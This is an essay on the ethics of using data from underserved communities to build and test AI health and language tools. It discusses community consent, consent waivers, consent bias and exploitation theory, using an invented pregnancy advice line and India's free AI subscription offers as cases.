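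The argument for requiring a community's agreement starts from self-determination, a people's right to govern its own affairs. Those affairs include data about the people and tools built from its language, because both affect how outsiders see the people and what services it gets. An outsider who uses the data without asking therefore makes a decision that belonged to the people. Since the people has institutions that can answer, the outsider must ask them, even if individual members have already agreed.

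Penda Health's patients in Nairobi share an income level and a set of clinics, but they have no right to govern themselves as a group, separately from other Kenyans. They govern themselves as citizens, so their county or national government is the closest equivalent to a council, and its agreement matters to some extent. But a ministry that has commissioned a free service has its own reasons to accept the company's terms, and poor neighbourhoods often have little influence over it.

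The case for requiring community agreement is even weaker for speakers of a large language. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, in Nigeria, Niger and elsewhere, and no institution could give permission on their behalf. It would be odd if one could, because a Hausa-speaking programmer in Kano has as good a claim to build a Hausa model as anyone. Speakers do share an interest in whether the model understands their dialect, which is a reason to test it well but not to let them block it.

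Patients who share a disease resemble the Havasupai in one respect, since findings can harm all of them. The study of HIV records in Tanzania aimed to predict who would drop out of care, and a clumsy report of its results could give clinics a reason to treat every patient as unreliable. Associations of people with HIV, which exist in many countries, could have warned the researchers of this risk. Most patients never joined one, though, so an association can speak about their interests but has no authority over them.

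So the premise about shared harm applies to many underserved groups, but the premise about self-government mostly does not. Shared harm is a good reason to consult a group's representatives early, let them comment on findings before publication and answer their objections. It does not by itself justify a veto, because someone who refuses on behalf of others must have the authority to do so. Indigenous peoples have that authority for reasons unrelated to being underserved, such as having governed themselves before the present state existed.

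It is not always clear which communities must also agree. India's government regards all Indians as indigenous, yet peoples such as the Santals, who have their own language and village councils, have a strong claim to decide collectively. A company that relied on official recognition alone would ask too few communities for consent.

### Who speaks for the group?

Even a recognised people may be hard to consult. According to Te Hiku, 84% of the members of its five tribes live outside the Far North, so a meeting there would miss most of them. Many people also belong to more than one group. Katipa, the speaker for the synthetic Māori voice, is affiliated with all three tribes now in the talks, so consent from one council would not be enough. Local Contexts, an organisation that supplies labels for Indigenous data, has one for material in which several communities have rights, so users at least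 know to ask more than one.

Community agreement is harder to settle when a people lives in several countries. The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and have separate elected parliaments in the first three. If one parliament allows a Sámi speech model and another refuses, a developer will be tempted to collect its data where the answer was yes. Even if the developer used only the recordings each parliament had allowed, the finished model would work across the whole language area, including where permission was refused. There is no neat solution, but a cautious developer would ask all the parliaments before starting and treat a refusal as a reason to renegotiate.

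The most serious objection concerns members who disagree. When the council agrees and a woman does not, her refusal should stand, because the community's consent is required in addition to hers. The harder case is when a council might refuse while thousands of women want the service, or want their messages to help improve it. Its refusal should apply only to pooling messages for uses beyond the service, not to medical advice, which each woman may seek for herself. That still overrides the women who want to contribute. But self-government usually includes some power to bind a minority, and a woman who can still give her story to whomever she likes has lost relatively little.

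Councils may also represent the wrong people. If older men run one, they might agree to share what women said in confidence in exchange for a new road, or block research on domestic violence that women want. The San of southern Africa, who have received payments for their plant knowledge, face a similar question about who should share the money. The company can't choose a people's leaders, but it can insist that women who have used the line take part in the decision, as E2's requirement of representation from relevant communities would allow. Because this condition interferes with the people's self-government, the company should make the request openly and let the council organise the women's part in its own way.

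### Consent by a randomly chosen assembly

Groups without a council might decide through a panel chosen by lot. Kyi and colleagues propose such panels, called consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies Ireland used to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. A company or regulator first submits a written request explaining what it wants to do with the data and why. Organisers then invite a random sample of those affected, often 10,000 to 30,000 people, and draw 30 to 200 members from the volunteers so that the panel resembles the whole group. Members hear from the company, its critics and independent experts before they deliberate. They can agree, refuse or negotiate conditions.

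The proposal suits interaction data for two reasons. An assembly would decide about a purpose, such as training commercial health models on patients' messages, and could give different answers for different types of organisation without meeting again for each company. Groups with particular reasons for concern could also decide separately, so that a general majority would not decide for them.

The company in the invented example could text 10,000 women and bring 60 of them together for a few days. If travel, childcare and lost wages came to $500 per woman, the total would be $30,000. That is 15 cents for every woman using the line, or about 6% of what the service costs.

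Nobody has yet tried a consent assembly, and Kyi and colleagues present it as a design to be tested. They cite a study in which 75% of the policies that citizens' assemblies proposed had the support of more than 90% of members. Careful discussion may have produced that agreement, but people may also find it hard to keep dissenting in a friendly group. The lottery is also biased, because people have to volunteer. An unmarried teenager who has told only the line about her pregnancy will not come to a meeting of its users, though she might join a remote session without cameras.

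A citizens' assembly advises a government that voters can remove, while a consent assembly would give permission to use other people's data. Its members would be drawn by lot, not elected, and would have no more authority than strangers to give away another woman's confidences. The assembly's agreement therefore cannot replace each woman's own consent to having her data used to train a model for sale. Its refusal, however, could reasonably stop the company from asking at all, to protect women who would have clicked yes without understanding.

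An assembly could be more useful for evaluation, because asking every woman for consent might leave the most dangerous pregnancies out of the test set. It could set the terms on which the company uses a small sample for testing, and each woman could still opt out by text.

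## When data may ethically be used without asking

Asking every woman on the invented pregnancy line for permission could leave the most dangerous pregnancies out of its test set. Hospitals have the same difficulty with medical records, and ethics committees often let researchers study those records without consent. The strongest argument for treating interaction data the same way is safety. An operator that never checks its system against real messages will not find the emergencies the system misses. Checking does each woman very little harm if few people read her message and none of them learns who she is. If the operator checks only the messages of women who agreed, its results will probably look better than they should, and the women it leaves out may be the ones the system serves worst.

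### The three conditions for a waiver

A waiver is an ethics committee's permission to do research without the participants' consent. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) set out when a committee may grant one in its 2016 guidelines for health research. Guideline 10 has three conditions, and a study has to meet all of them:

1. Researchers could not feasibly or practicably do the study without the waiver.
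2. The study has important social value.
3. It poses no more than minimal risk to the participants.

Minimal risk usually means no more risk than people face in daily life or at a routine check-up. When researchers reuse stored data, CIOMS also requires minimal risk to the group the participants belong to. A study that searched the women's messages for local remedies could fail on that ground alone, because the finding about the herb harmed a whole district.

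Most of the argument is about the word "practicable". *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, which compares international, American, Canadian and British guidelines, finds that all of them allow a waiver only when getting consent is impracticable, and that mere inconvenience is not enough. Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022) note in *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* that scholars interpret this condition in different ways. An operator that texts its users every week cannot claim that it is unable to reach them, but it can sometimes claim that asking would spoil the study. Canada's wording suits that claim best, because its test is whether researchers could answer their question properly if they needed consent first.

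CIOMS also describes an informed opt-out for data from routine care. Researchers may use the data unless the person objects, provided that she knows about the arrangement, has enough information, knows she can withdraw and has a genuine chance to object. In "contexts of heightened vulnerability", researchers need explicit consent instead. Pregnant women with hardly any access to a doctor are plausibly in such a context, so an independent committee should decide whether an opt-out is enough.

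### The five uses against the three conditions

Whether the law allows a use is a separate question. The table applies the ethical conditions to the pregnancy line.

| Use | Would asking defeat the purpose? | Social value | Risk to the women | Waiver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the service | No | High | Low | Not needed, because the woman asked for an answer |
| Watching for faults and harm | Yes | High | Low, if staff keep messages confidential | Yes |
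| Evaluation | Often, because refusals distort the score | High for this line, less certain for other products | Low, if the operator controls the test set tightly | Usually, with an opt-out |
| Training a model for sale elsewhere | No | Real, but much of it goes to distant customers | Hard to limit or reverse | No |
| Publishing | No | Moderate | Low for totals, high for messages | For totals only |

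Safety monitoring is the easiest use of data to justify without asking. Its closest precedent is disease surveillance, in which health authorities count cases of measles or HIV without asking each patient. In its guidelines on surveillance ethics, the World Health Organization (2017) says that people have an obligation to contribute when the data must be complete and protections are in place, and that consent is then not ethically required. A pregnancy line is similar, because a fault affecting women who had refused would go unnoticed if the nurses could not look at their messages.

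A company may ethically use the messages people send to its health line, without asking them, to test the line itself. The case for this is weaker if the company keeps the same 5,000 messages to test every health product it builds. Those later tests may still be useful to someone, but they are less urgent, and the company has years to ask for consent.

Training a model for sale does not justify using messages without asking, because refusals would leave the company with fewer messages but would not make any result misleading. A company with 200,000 users can at least ask before it concludes that too few will agree, even if the language has so little text that every refusal matters and a model in it would have great social value. The risk is also harder to control than in evaluation, since nobody can simply remove a message from a trained model.

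Publishing the test messages without asking would not be ethical, because there are only 5,000 of them and the company could ask the women who wrote them.

### Do patients owe something in return?

Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, go further than a waiver and argue that patients have a duty to contribute. One of the group is Peter Pronovost, whose checklist project against hospital infections ran into the US research rules. A learning health care system is one in which staff continually study the care they give and use the results to change it. The argument has roughly these steps:

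1. Everyone in a society has an interest in good, affordable and fair health care.
2. Securing it takes information from nearly all patients.
3. Each patient benefits from what earlier patients' records taught.
4. People who benefit from a shared practice owe a proportionate return.
5. Fees and taxes do not discharge this debt, because they supply no information.

Patients ought to take part in low-risk learning, such as reviews of de-identified records. They have no duty to join a trial of a new device, which would still need their express consent. A clinician's rereading of an anonymous message to correct a triage rule counts as low-risk learning.

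A random sample of 5,000 of the pregnancy line's 3 million messages would be enough for most tests, so the claim that learning takes information from nearly everyone is too strong here. Each woman would have to accept that her message might be in the sample, which asks much less of her than handing over everything she wrote.

The claim about past benefits assumes a reasonably fair system. Faden and colleagues describe members of one society who take turns as patients. A woman who lives four hours from a clinic has gained very little from earlier patients' records, and it would be odd to tell her that she owes her data in return. The framework partly meets this objection because one of its seven obligations is to address unjust inequalities, and Faden and colleagues regard it as deficient if any obligation is missing. A health system that neglects poor districts therefore cannot consistently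 use the framework to demand data from them.

A mother who uses the advice line gets free advice that she would otherwise lack, and clinicians improve that advice by checking other women's messages. A modest duty to let them check hers too seems fair, but she owes it to the other mothers. If the line closes after two years, later mothers get nothing from her contribution.

She may also owe something to the foreign company that built the line. Faden and colleagues expect pharmaceutical companies and private hospitals to take part in learning, so a company could do the checking. But reciprocity requires that what it learns come back to people like those who supplied the data. Repairing the line meets that requirement, but selling the model to clinics in other countries does not, and those clinics have given these women nothing.

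Faden and colleagues also make taking part in such learning a condition of being a patient in the system. A patient who objects can go elsewhere in a city with several hospitals, but a woman who objects on the pregnancy line would lose the only advice she has. Her duty to take part is better understood as a good reason to help than as a condition of using the line.

*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) describes even that duty as imperfect, meaning that people may decide how and when to fulfil it, for example by giving blood or money instead of data. The state may tax people without asking which purposes they support, but Ploug thinks they should choose the purposes their health data serve, because those data are personal and their uses are more specific. This argument is persuasive for commercial training but weaker for safety monitoring, because no gift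 of blood or money will reveal that the software misreads messages like theirs.

Ploug also objects that privacy breaches are not the only harm. In studies, 12% to 15% of patients withheld information from health staff because of privacy worries. If women on the pregnancy line began to hide symptoms, the advice would become less safe and the test data less accurate. Research can also stigmatise people without identifying anyone. Ploug's example is a study that put the extra yearly health care cost of a person with obesity at about €1,400, a figure that could reinforce existing prejudice.

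### The argument from inclusion

A system that nobody has tested on a group may fail that group without anyone noticing. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip, are a well-known example. Hospitals had relied on them for decades when Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared the devices' readings with blood tests in American hospital patients. Among patients with an acceptable reading of 92% to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen according to the blood test.

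Excluding people from research to protect them can also leave gaps in the evidence about their care. Faden and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely studied medicines in pregnant women, for fear of harming the foetus, so doctors have little evidence on how to treat a pregnant woman's chronic illness.

Language models have a comparable gap. In *MMLU-ProX* (2025), Xuan and colleagues gave 36 models the same exam questions in different languages and found that performance fell by up to 24.3% in languages with little online text. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap, but an operator can't know how large it still is in its users' language without testing. Exam scores are also weak evidence of how well a model will understand a frightened woman's spelling.

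The need to include a neglected group is a strong reason to evaluate a model on its messages, but a weak reason to train a model for sale on them. It does not by itself justify skipping consent, since the operator could test on messages from women who agreed, or pay speakers to write some. Inclusion supports a waiver only if asking for consent would cause the group to be left out of the data again.

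### How those who agree differ from those who refuse

Consent bias is the distortion that arises when people who agree to share their data differ from those who do not. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviews 15 studies of requests to reuse health records. The most informative one randomised 1,129 Australian mothers to an opt-in or an opt-out letter about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Only 21% of the opt-in group agreed, while 96% of the opt-out group stayed in. University-educated mothers were more than three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. In the opt-out group, education and income made no significant difference to participation.

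Refusers can also be sicker. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, 13% of the women without recorded consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who consented. The register did not separate refusals from omissions, so some of these women may never have received the request. This matters little for the bias, since they were missing from the data either way.

This could mislead the pregnancy line's operator. Suppose 1,000 women report emergencies, 800 in the main dialect and 200 in another. The software misses 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 100 emergencies in all (10%). If 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second agree to let their messages be used for testing, the test set holds 640 emergencies from the first group and 40 from the second, with 44 misses. The operator would measure a miss rate of 6.5%, about a third below the true rate.

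Statisticians can correct for this by giving the smaller group's results more weight, which would bring the estimate back to 10%. That works only if the operator knows how many women in each group refused and those who agreed resemble the others in their group. With only 40 messages, the 30% miss rate could also easily come out anywhere from 16% to 44%.

Ploug considers the possibility of consent bias a weak reason to make participation mandatory, and the size of the bias varies widely. Across the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues pooled, about 86% of people agreed when asked aloud and 57% when asked by post. In the Nairobi trial, where assistants asked in person, only 3% of eligible patients declined. A text-message line is more like a postal request, so consent bias is a greater concern there. Even so, the Australian trial is better evidence for an opt-out than for removing the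 choice.

England has run a national opt-out for health records since 2018. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, which describes a dataset of London eye patients, gives the opt-out rate as 5.6% in July 2025, slightly higher among women than men. But low rates depend on trust. *NHS national data opt-outs* reports that opt-outs had little effect on how representative the data were up to May 2021. Over the next month, more young adults opted out in response to a plan to collect family doctors' records.

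### What people say they would accept

A study of fairness audits suggests that it is hard to guess whether most users would consent, though an operator that doesn't ask may assume they would. An auditor has to know which applicants are Black to learn whether hiring software rejects them more often, and many people are reluctant to say. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 European job seekers about ways to share such data and analysed 795 of the replies in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*.

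One option hid each answer even from the auditor. If a person's group has the code 3, the software picks a random number, say 41, and gives the hiring company 44 (3 + 41) and an independent body −38 (3 − 41). The average of the two numbers is 3, but neither side can learn anything from its number alone. Together, they can compute each group's hiring rate from these numbers without seeing anyone's answer. This raised acceptance from 76 to 86 on a scale from 0 to 100.

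Respondents were more comfortable with regulators and auditors running the audit (74) than with the companies that build the software (64). Surprisingly, given the argument about waivers, they rated using their data to develop and evaluate the system (79) above using it for evaluation alone (72). He and colleagues suspect that people thought the wider use would contribute more to fairness. Non-white respondents accepted the wider use more readily than white respondents, which makes sense if they expect more from a fairer system. This is some evidence that people care at least as much about whom a use helps as about whether it changes a model.

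These were hypothetical choices by paid volunteers, three quarters of whom had a university education. Their answers were also inconsistent. They put money near the bottom when they ranked the features of an audit, but payment influenced them most when they chose between complete designs. An operator that treats its users' survey answers as permission could therefore get a different answer by changing the question.

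### What should take the place of consent

An operator that uses data without asking should at least tell users. Faden and colleagues want health systems to tell patients repeatedly that they learn from treating them, with concrete examples of how this has improved care. On the pregnancy line, a spoken message at sign-up could explain that clinicians reread some messages to check the answers, and that a woman can keep her messages out of the test set by texting a single word. The spoken message should also say that she cannot opt out of safety monitoring.

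Independent review matters more when nobody asks the users, because no one else can refuse on their behalf. WHO considers research-style review of every project unsuitable for surveillance, and a committee could not approve each daily check of a chatbot. It could approve the monitoring programme as a whole, examine each new kind of evaluation, and review the programme again when the operator changes the model. Ploug doubts that committees can adequately protect individuals' values. Giving seats to women who have used the line would help, but would not fully resolve his concern.

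A waiver of consent for one purpose should not permit every other use of the data. CIOMS holds that researchers must ask again when they go beyond what donors agreed to, and a waiver should have similar limits. The ministry could keep the 5,000 messages on its own computers and let the company run its models there, so that the company received only the scores. The committee could also set a date for deleting the messages and forbid training on them.

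The operator should also report back to users. WHO warns that those who collect surveillance data and do not share the results "might rightly be accused of exploiting" the people concerned. Once a year, the operator could tell users how many emergencies the line had missed and what had changed since.

Reporting results to individuals is harder. Early in the HIV epidemic, when there was no treatment, health authorities ran anonymous blood surveys and told nobody their result. Once treatment existed, this became difficult to defend, and WHO notes that guidelines now favour giving results to people who consent to receive them. Similarly, a clinician grading past messages for a test set may find one from last week in which the software missed a dangerous blood pressure, and someone should phone the woman who sent it. To allow this, the operator has to grade recent messages quickly and keep a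 protected link to each sender until the grading is done.

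## Whether a free service is a fair price for the data

Even if every woman on the invented pregnancy line understood the company's request and freely agreed to it, the company might still be giving them too little for their messages. Operators often answer that the service compensates the women, because they get free advice and the company gets records to learn from. Whether that is fair depends on what can make a deal unfair when both sides gain, and philosophers who write about exploitation disagree about that.

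### Exploitation without threats, lies or harm

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). Taking advantage can be fair, as when a chess player uses a weakness in an opponent's defence.

Exploitation often comes with coercion, deception and harm, but it can occur without any of them. The ministry would coerce a woman if it threatened to withdraw antenatal care it owes her unless she handed over her messages. The company would deceive her if it told her no human would read them. It would harm her if it leaked them, or if its advice left her worse off than she would have been without the line.

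Suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays a passing trader $1,000 for a bottle of water. The trader did not strand her, tells her the truth about the water and saves her life, but most people still think he wronged her. She is much better off than if he had walked past, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. Claims of exploitation rest on the second comparison.

### The pregnancy line in dollars

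Suppose the company pays for the line itself, and that the figures for each woman are these:

| | The woman | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Advice worth $30 to her | Messages worth $6.50 in later income, after the other costs of building and selling the model |
| Gives up | Privacy that she would not part with for less than $1 | $2.50 to run the line |
| Gains | $29 | $4 |

The deal creates $33 of gains, and the woman gets 88% of them. If a fair deal divided the gains equally, she would be exploiting the company, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about the hiker. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gains from the sale, even though she is the one being exploited.

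People in desperate need gain enormously from almost any offer that meets the need, so a large gain does not show that the terms were fair. The emergencies an operator's line has caught are an excellent reason to run the line, but they do not show that the free service is fair compensation for users' data.

### Wertheimer's test: the price in a fair market

Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996), which shaped the modern debate, proposes a different standard. A price is fair if a competitive market would produce it, with both sides well informed and neither under undue pressure. In such a market, other traders would undercut the man in the desert, and water would sell for a dollar or two, however thirsty the buyer was.

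This test treats a free service in return for data as two trades. The woman buys advice, which competing suppliers would sell for about what it costs them, $2.50. She also sells her messages. The company's offer is fair if the messages would sell for about $2.50 too. What the advice is worth to her doesn't affect the result, just as the value of the hiker's life doesn't.

The messages could be worth much more than the $2.50 per woman that the company provides in free service. Suppose several developers bid for the whole collection and each would accept a profit of 50 cents per woman. If the model earned $6.50 per woman, the bidding would reach $6, and the company would be underpaying by $3.50 per woman, or $700,000 in total. If the model earned only $3 per woman, the bidding would stop at $2.50, exactly what the company already provides, and the free line would be a fair price.

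The result also depends on whether the women sell their messages separately or together. A company that already has messages from 199,999 women would pay almost nothing for those of one more, because her 15 messages barely change the model. The market price for a woman selling alone is therefore close to zero, and the free line overpays her. If the women sell as one body, the line may underpay them by more than half. A strictly competitive market excludes a single seller, so the lower price seems to be the relevant one. This is awkward for Wertheimer, because his test then puts almost no value on a collection that earns the company $1.3 million.

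Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the philosopher Ruth Sample makes the broader complaint that the market standard is too conservative. A market price reflects what each side already has, and a woman with no clinic has very little to bargain with.

These calculations assume that the company pays for the line. If the ministry or a donor pays, as donors mostly do for PROMPTS in Kenya, the women still get free advice, but the company has given them nothing in return for their messages.

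### Accounts that look behind the deal

Structural accounts locate the wrong in the conditions that make an offer attractive. Hillel Steiner's version is precise enough to apply to the pregnancy line. On his view, one person exploits another if, because of an earlier injustice, the first gains more from their dealings and the second gains less than they otherwise would have, even if the exploiter did not commit that injustice.

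Suppose the state owes every district basic antenatal care and has neglected this one. If the village had a nurse, a woman there might value advice by text at only 50 cents. She values her privacy at $1, so she would then turn the company down unless it offered more. The company gets her messages in exchange for a free advice line only because the state failed her. On Steiner's account that is exploitation, even if $2.50 is the market price.

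One objection is that many people earn an honest living from other people's misfortunes. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski imagines an arsonist who burns down a house and a builder who charges the owner the normal price to rebuild it. The builder profits from an injustice but does not seem to exploit anyone. This suggests checking whether the company offers women in neglected districts the same terms as women who live beside a hospital. If it would ask the women near the hospital for permission, or pay them, but does neither in the neglected districts, it no longer resembles the builder.

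Robert Goodin thinks that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. A village cut off by a mountain range would then have the same claim as one that the state neglected. Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue that someone who profits from dealing with people in need must see that their basic needs are met. This duty is hard to apply to small trades. Someone who buys an apple from a poor stallholder does not have to feed her for a year, and it is also hard to say how much health care someone should get for sending 15 messages.

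*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* lists Wertheimer, Steiner and Sample among the many theorists who trace the wrong of exploitation to an unfair distribution. They therefore disagree mainly about what to compare the deal with. Three cases show where the market test and Steiner's account lead to different conclusions.

| Case | Fair-market test | Steiner's account |
|---|---|---|
| The women's messages would fetch $2.50, and the state has neglected their district | Fair | Exploitative, because neglect lowered what they could ask |
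| The messages would fetch $6, and the women live near good clinics | Unfair by $3.50 | Fair, unless some other injustice weakened their position |
| A well-paid engineer gives voice recordings for free software in her language, and the recordings would fetch more than the software costs | Unfair | Depends on whether an injustice, such as a state's suppression of the language, explains the lack of software |

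The remedies differ too. Under the market test, the company can make the price fair by paying $3.50 more. Under Steiner's account, the money helps, but the district still has no nurse, and supplying one is mainly the state's duty.

Whether a company is to blame for an unfair price is a separate question. Benjamin Ferguson argues that an unfair deal is exploitation only if the person who gains believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other. An AI company may not know what its users' messages are worth. HelpMum's tests in Nigeria, for example, did not separate the effect of mothers' chat logs from that of the other training data. But a developer can train one version of a model with the messages and one without, and compare them. If a company could run this comparison but prefers not to know the result, its ignorance is a weak excuse.

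### If staying away is allowed, can helping on unfair terms be worse?

The company could have stayed out of the country. Nobody would then have accused it of exploiting anyone, but 200,000 women would have had no advice line. It seems odd that a company which leaves each woman $29 better off should deserve more blame than one that does nothing for her.

Wertheimer called the principle behind this thought the "non-worseness claim". It holds that dealing with someone cannot be worse than leaving them alone, provided that you have a right to leave them alone, both sides gain and consent, and nobody else suffers. Most theorists of exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt it, but they struggle to say where it fails because no party would have been better off without the deal.

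The claim's conditions limit its use. A ministry that owes pregnant women care has no right to do nothing for them, so it can't use the claim to defend a bad bargain it struck on their behalf. The company's use of the data may also harm people who never agreed to it. For example, publishing a finding about a herb could shame a whole district, including women who never texted the line. The claim can be used to defend at most a private company whose use of the data affects only the women who agreed.

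Even when people are free not to help, it may be wrong for them to help only partly. The philosopher Joe Horton (2017) imagines two children about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way the rubble will crush your arms. You may walk away, since nobody has to make such a sacrifice. But if you accept the injury, it would be wrong to save only one child, even though that is better for her than if you had walked away.

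The comparison with the company is imperfect, because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, while a fairer price would cost the company $3.50 per woman. The comparison fits best where a benefit is nearly free to provide. Letting clinics in the same districts use the finished model would cost the company little more than the computing, and refusing that is much harder to excuse than refusing to pay the women more.

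One could also accept that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them and conclude that neglect may be worse than we thought, as a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests. Firms that never considered a service for these women would then deserve some of the criticism directed at the firm that did.

Whether a deal is unfair and whether a government should stop it are separate questions. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, an article about sweatshops, argues that we should sometimes allow a wrong in order to do more good. A ban on the pregnancy line would leave the women with the same needs and one fewer way to meet them. A ministry would do better to set terms. If it asks for another $3.50 per woman, the company still makes its 50 cents and will probably agree. If it asks for $5, the company would lose a dollar on each woman and stay away. The ministry doesn't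 know the company's figures, so it should ask to see them before bargaining.

### India's free AI plans

In late 2025, three AI companies gave away paid plans in India. A Reuters report, published by Tuoi Tre News as *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025), describes the terms.

| Plan | Who could have it | Usual price | Free for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go (OpenAI) | Anyone in India | $54 a year | 12 months, from 4 November 2025 |
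| Google AI Pro, with Gemini | Customers of the telecom company Reliance Jio | About $400 for 18 months | 18 months |
| Perplexity Pro, an AI search tool | Customers of the telecom company Airtel | $200 a year | 12 months |

By mid-December 2025, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India, up 607% in a year and more than double the American number. The free plan was about six weeks old, so it can explain only part of that growth. Gemini's growth is a better measure of a free offer's effect because it is counted from the launch of the Jio offer. Its daily users rose only 15%, to 17 million. India's share of Perplexity's daily users worldwide rose from 7% to more than a third in a year.

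Five analysts told Reuters that the offers would help the companies gather training data. Indians mix languages and dialects in ways largely missing from existing data, which the analysts saw as both a hard test for the models and material to train them on. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, called India "ground zero for the global AI land grab" in Analytics India Magazine. He thought the companies wanted to shape habits and dominate the market as well as train their models. *Airtel’s bold bet*, in the trade publication Storyboard18, described India as raw material for improving algorithms.

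These are outsiders' readings of the companies' motives, and OpenAI's public explanation was different. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said the company wanted more people in India to benefit from advanced AI, and OpenAI presented the offer as support for the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to TelecomTalk. None of the three companies answered Reuters' questions. Both explanations may be true, since a company can want both to widen access and to learn from its new users. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was building Hindi voices.

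Users could opt out of having their data used for training and keep the free plan. Anees Hassan, a doctoral student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that he worried about data harvesting and had opted out, but still used the free ChatGPT and Gemini plans for three hours a day. Sharing data for training was the default, however, and a company can expect many people not to change a default.

### What happened when the free year ran out

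The terms changed before the first free year was over. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and it extended them to India in August. IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026) reports that the advertisements appear below the answers for logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers. More than 50 brands were due to start in the first week, and small businesses could buy space from 725 rupees a day. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see chats and get only totals, such as the number of clicks. Users can control whether the advertisements are personalised and can clear their advertising data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI is bringing ads to ChatGPT in India* (2026).

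People who took the free year in November 2025 could not have taken advertising into account when they signed up. With advertisements, they were giving their attention as well as, by default, their data. OpenAI does not show advertisements beside sensitive subjects such as health, and this exception matters for underserved groups. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her pregnancy should not see any next to the answer.

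The first free years of ChatGPT Go in India ended on 4 November 2026 (Business Today, *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon*, 2026). People had to enter a payment method to claim the offer (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go now free for one year in India*, 2025). The plan now renews at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, and Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) gives the steps for doing so. Users who cancel early to avoid the charge may lose their remaining free access immediately under OpenAI's general terms for such offers (*ChatGPT Go promotions and referrals*).

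OpenAI reportedly offered certain subscribers three months at 99 rupees a month when they tried to cancel (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*). The offer could appear after they complained about the price and named Gemini as their alternative. Anyone who cancels can still use the ordinary free tier, which has lower limits and advertisements. The Jio offer will start to run out around May 2027, and Harveen Singh Chadha of the Indian AI company Sarvam expects it to bring Google income later. In an X post reported by Analytics India Magazine, he argued that people who get used to the free storage are more likely to start paying than to delete or move their files.

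### Did the free plans exploit anyone?

Most of the people who took the offers were in a much stronger position than the women on the pregnancy line. A doctoral student who can choose between three free assistants has bargaining power, and OpenAI's 99-rupee offer is evidence of it. Requiring a payment method also kept out some of the poorest people. IANS describes India's more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users as students, developers, educators and businesses.

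The Indian market seems to do fairly well on Wertheimer's test. Three large companies competed for the same users, which pushed the price of a $54 plan down to zero. The market is weak on information, because few users could know what their conversations were worth or that advertisements would follow. A smaller number of users, such as those with no other source of medical advice in their language, are closer to the pregnancy line, and the published totals do not show how many.

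The non-worseness claim also partly defends the companies, because they could have charged from the start, as OpenAI does in more than 100 countries. But the claim holds only if nobody else is harmed, and an Indian start-up that has to charge its customers may not survive against rivals that charge nothing. If local firms fail during the free period, users will have fewer choices once the companies start charging.

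### The charge of data colonialism

Some critics think that asking about price misses the main wrong. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call that wrong data colonialism. Colonial powers treated land, minerals and labour as theirs for the taking, and Couldry and Mejias argue that technology companies now treat the records of daily life in the same way, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Their comparison is about function, since both systems gather a resource on a vast scale and leave the profits with those who gathered it. They don't claim that today's companies match the violence of empire.

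In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac apply colonial history to AI. They describe companies that test systems in countries with weak legal protection before selling them at home. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used elections in Nigeria and Kenya to develop its tools, partly because data protection there was weaker. It planned to use the tools later in Britain and the United States. The people who bore the risk of an untried system were not its intended customers. The pregnancy line would repeat this pattern if the company sent an early version to poor districts and sold the corrected one abroad.

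In *Data Rich*, the journalist Karen Hao (2026) criticises the habit of calling poor countries "data rich". Governments that lack capital offer their people's data in exchange for a place in the AI industry, which she thinks gives rich countries even more power to set the agenda. She quotes the leaders of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, who say that colonisers took their land and then tried to sell it back to them, and that the same is now happening with their data.

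Some AI services come closer than others to selling people their own data back. If a company trained a Māori speech recogniser on Māori recordings and charged Māori for it, it would be selling them something close to their own speech. Most of what an Indian subscriber gets for 399 rupees a month comes from text and computing that have little to do with India. The pregnancy line lies in between, because its model already had general abilities but learned the local language from the women.

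Taking data also differs from taking land. A colonist who takes a field deprives its owner of it, but a woman whose message is copied by a company can still tell her story to anyone else. Critics can reply that the value is in the whole collection, which only the company has. A local developer who wanted to build a rival assistant would have to run a similar service for two years to collect 3 million messages. If the ministry kept a copy that local developers could use under proper safeguards, this objection would be much weaker.

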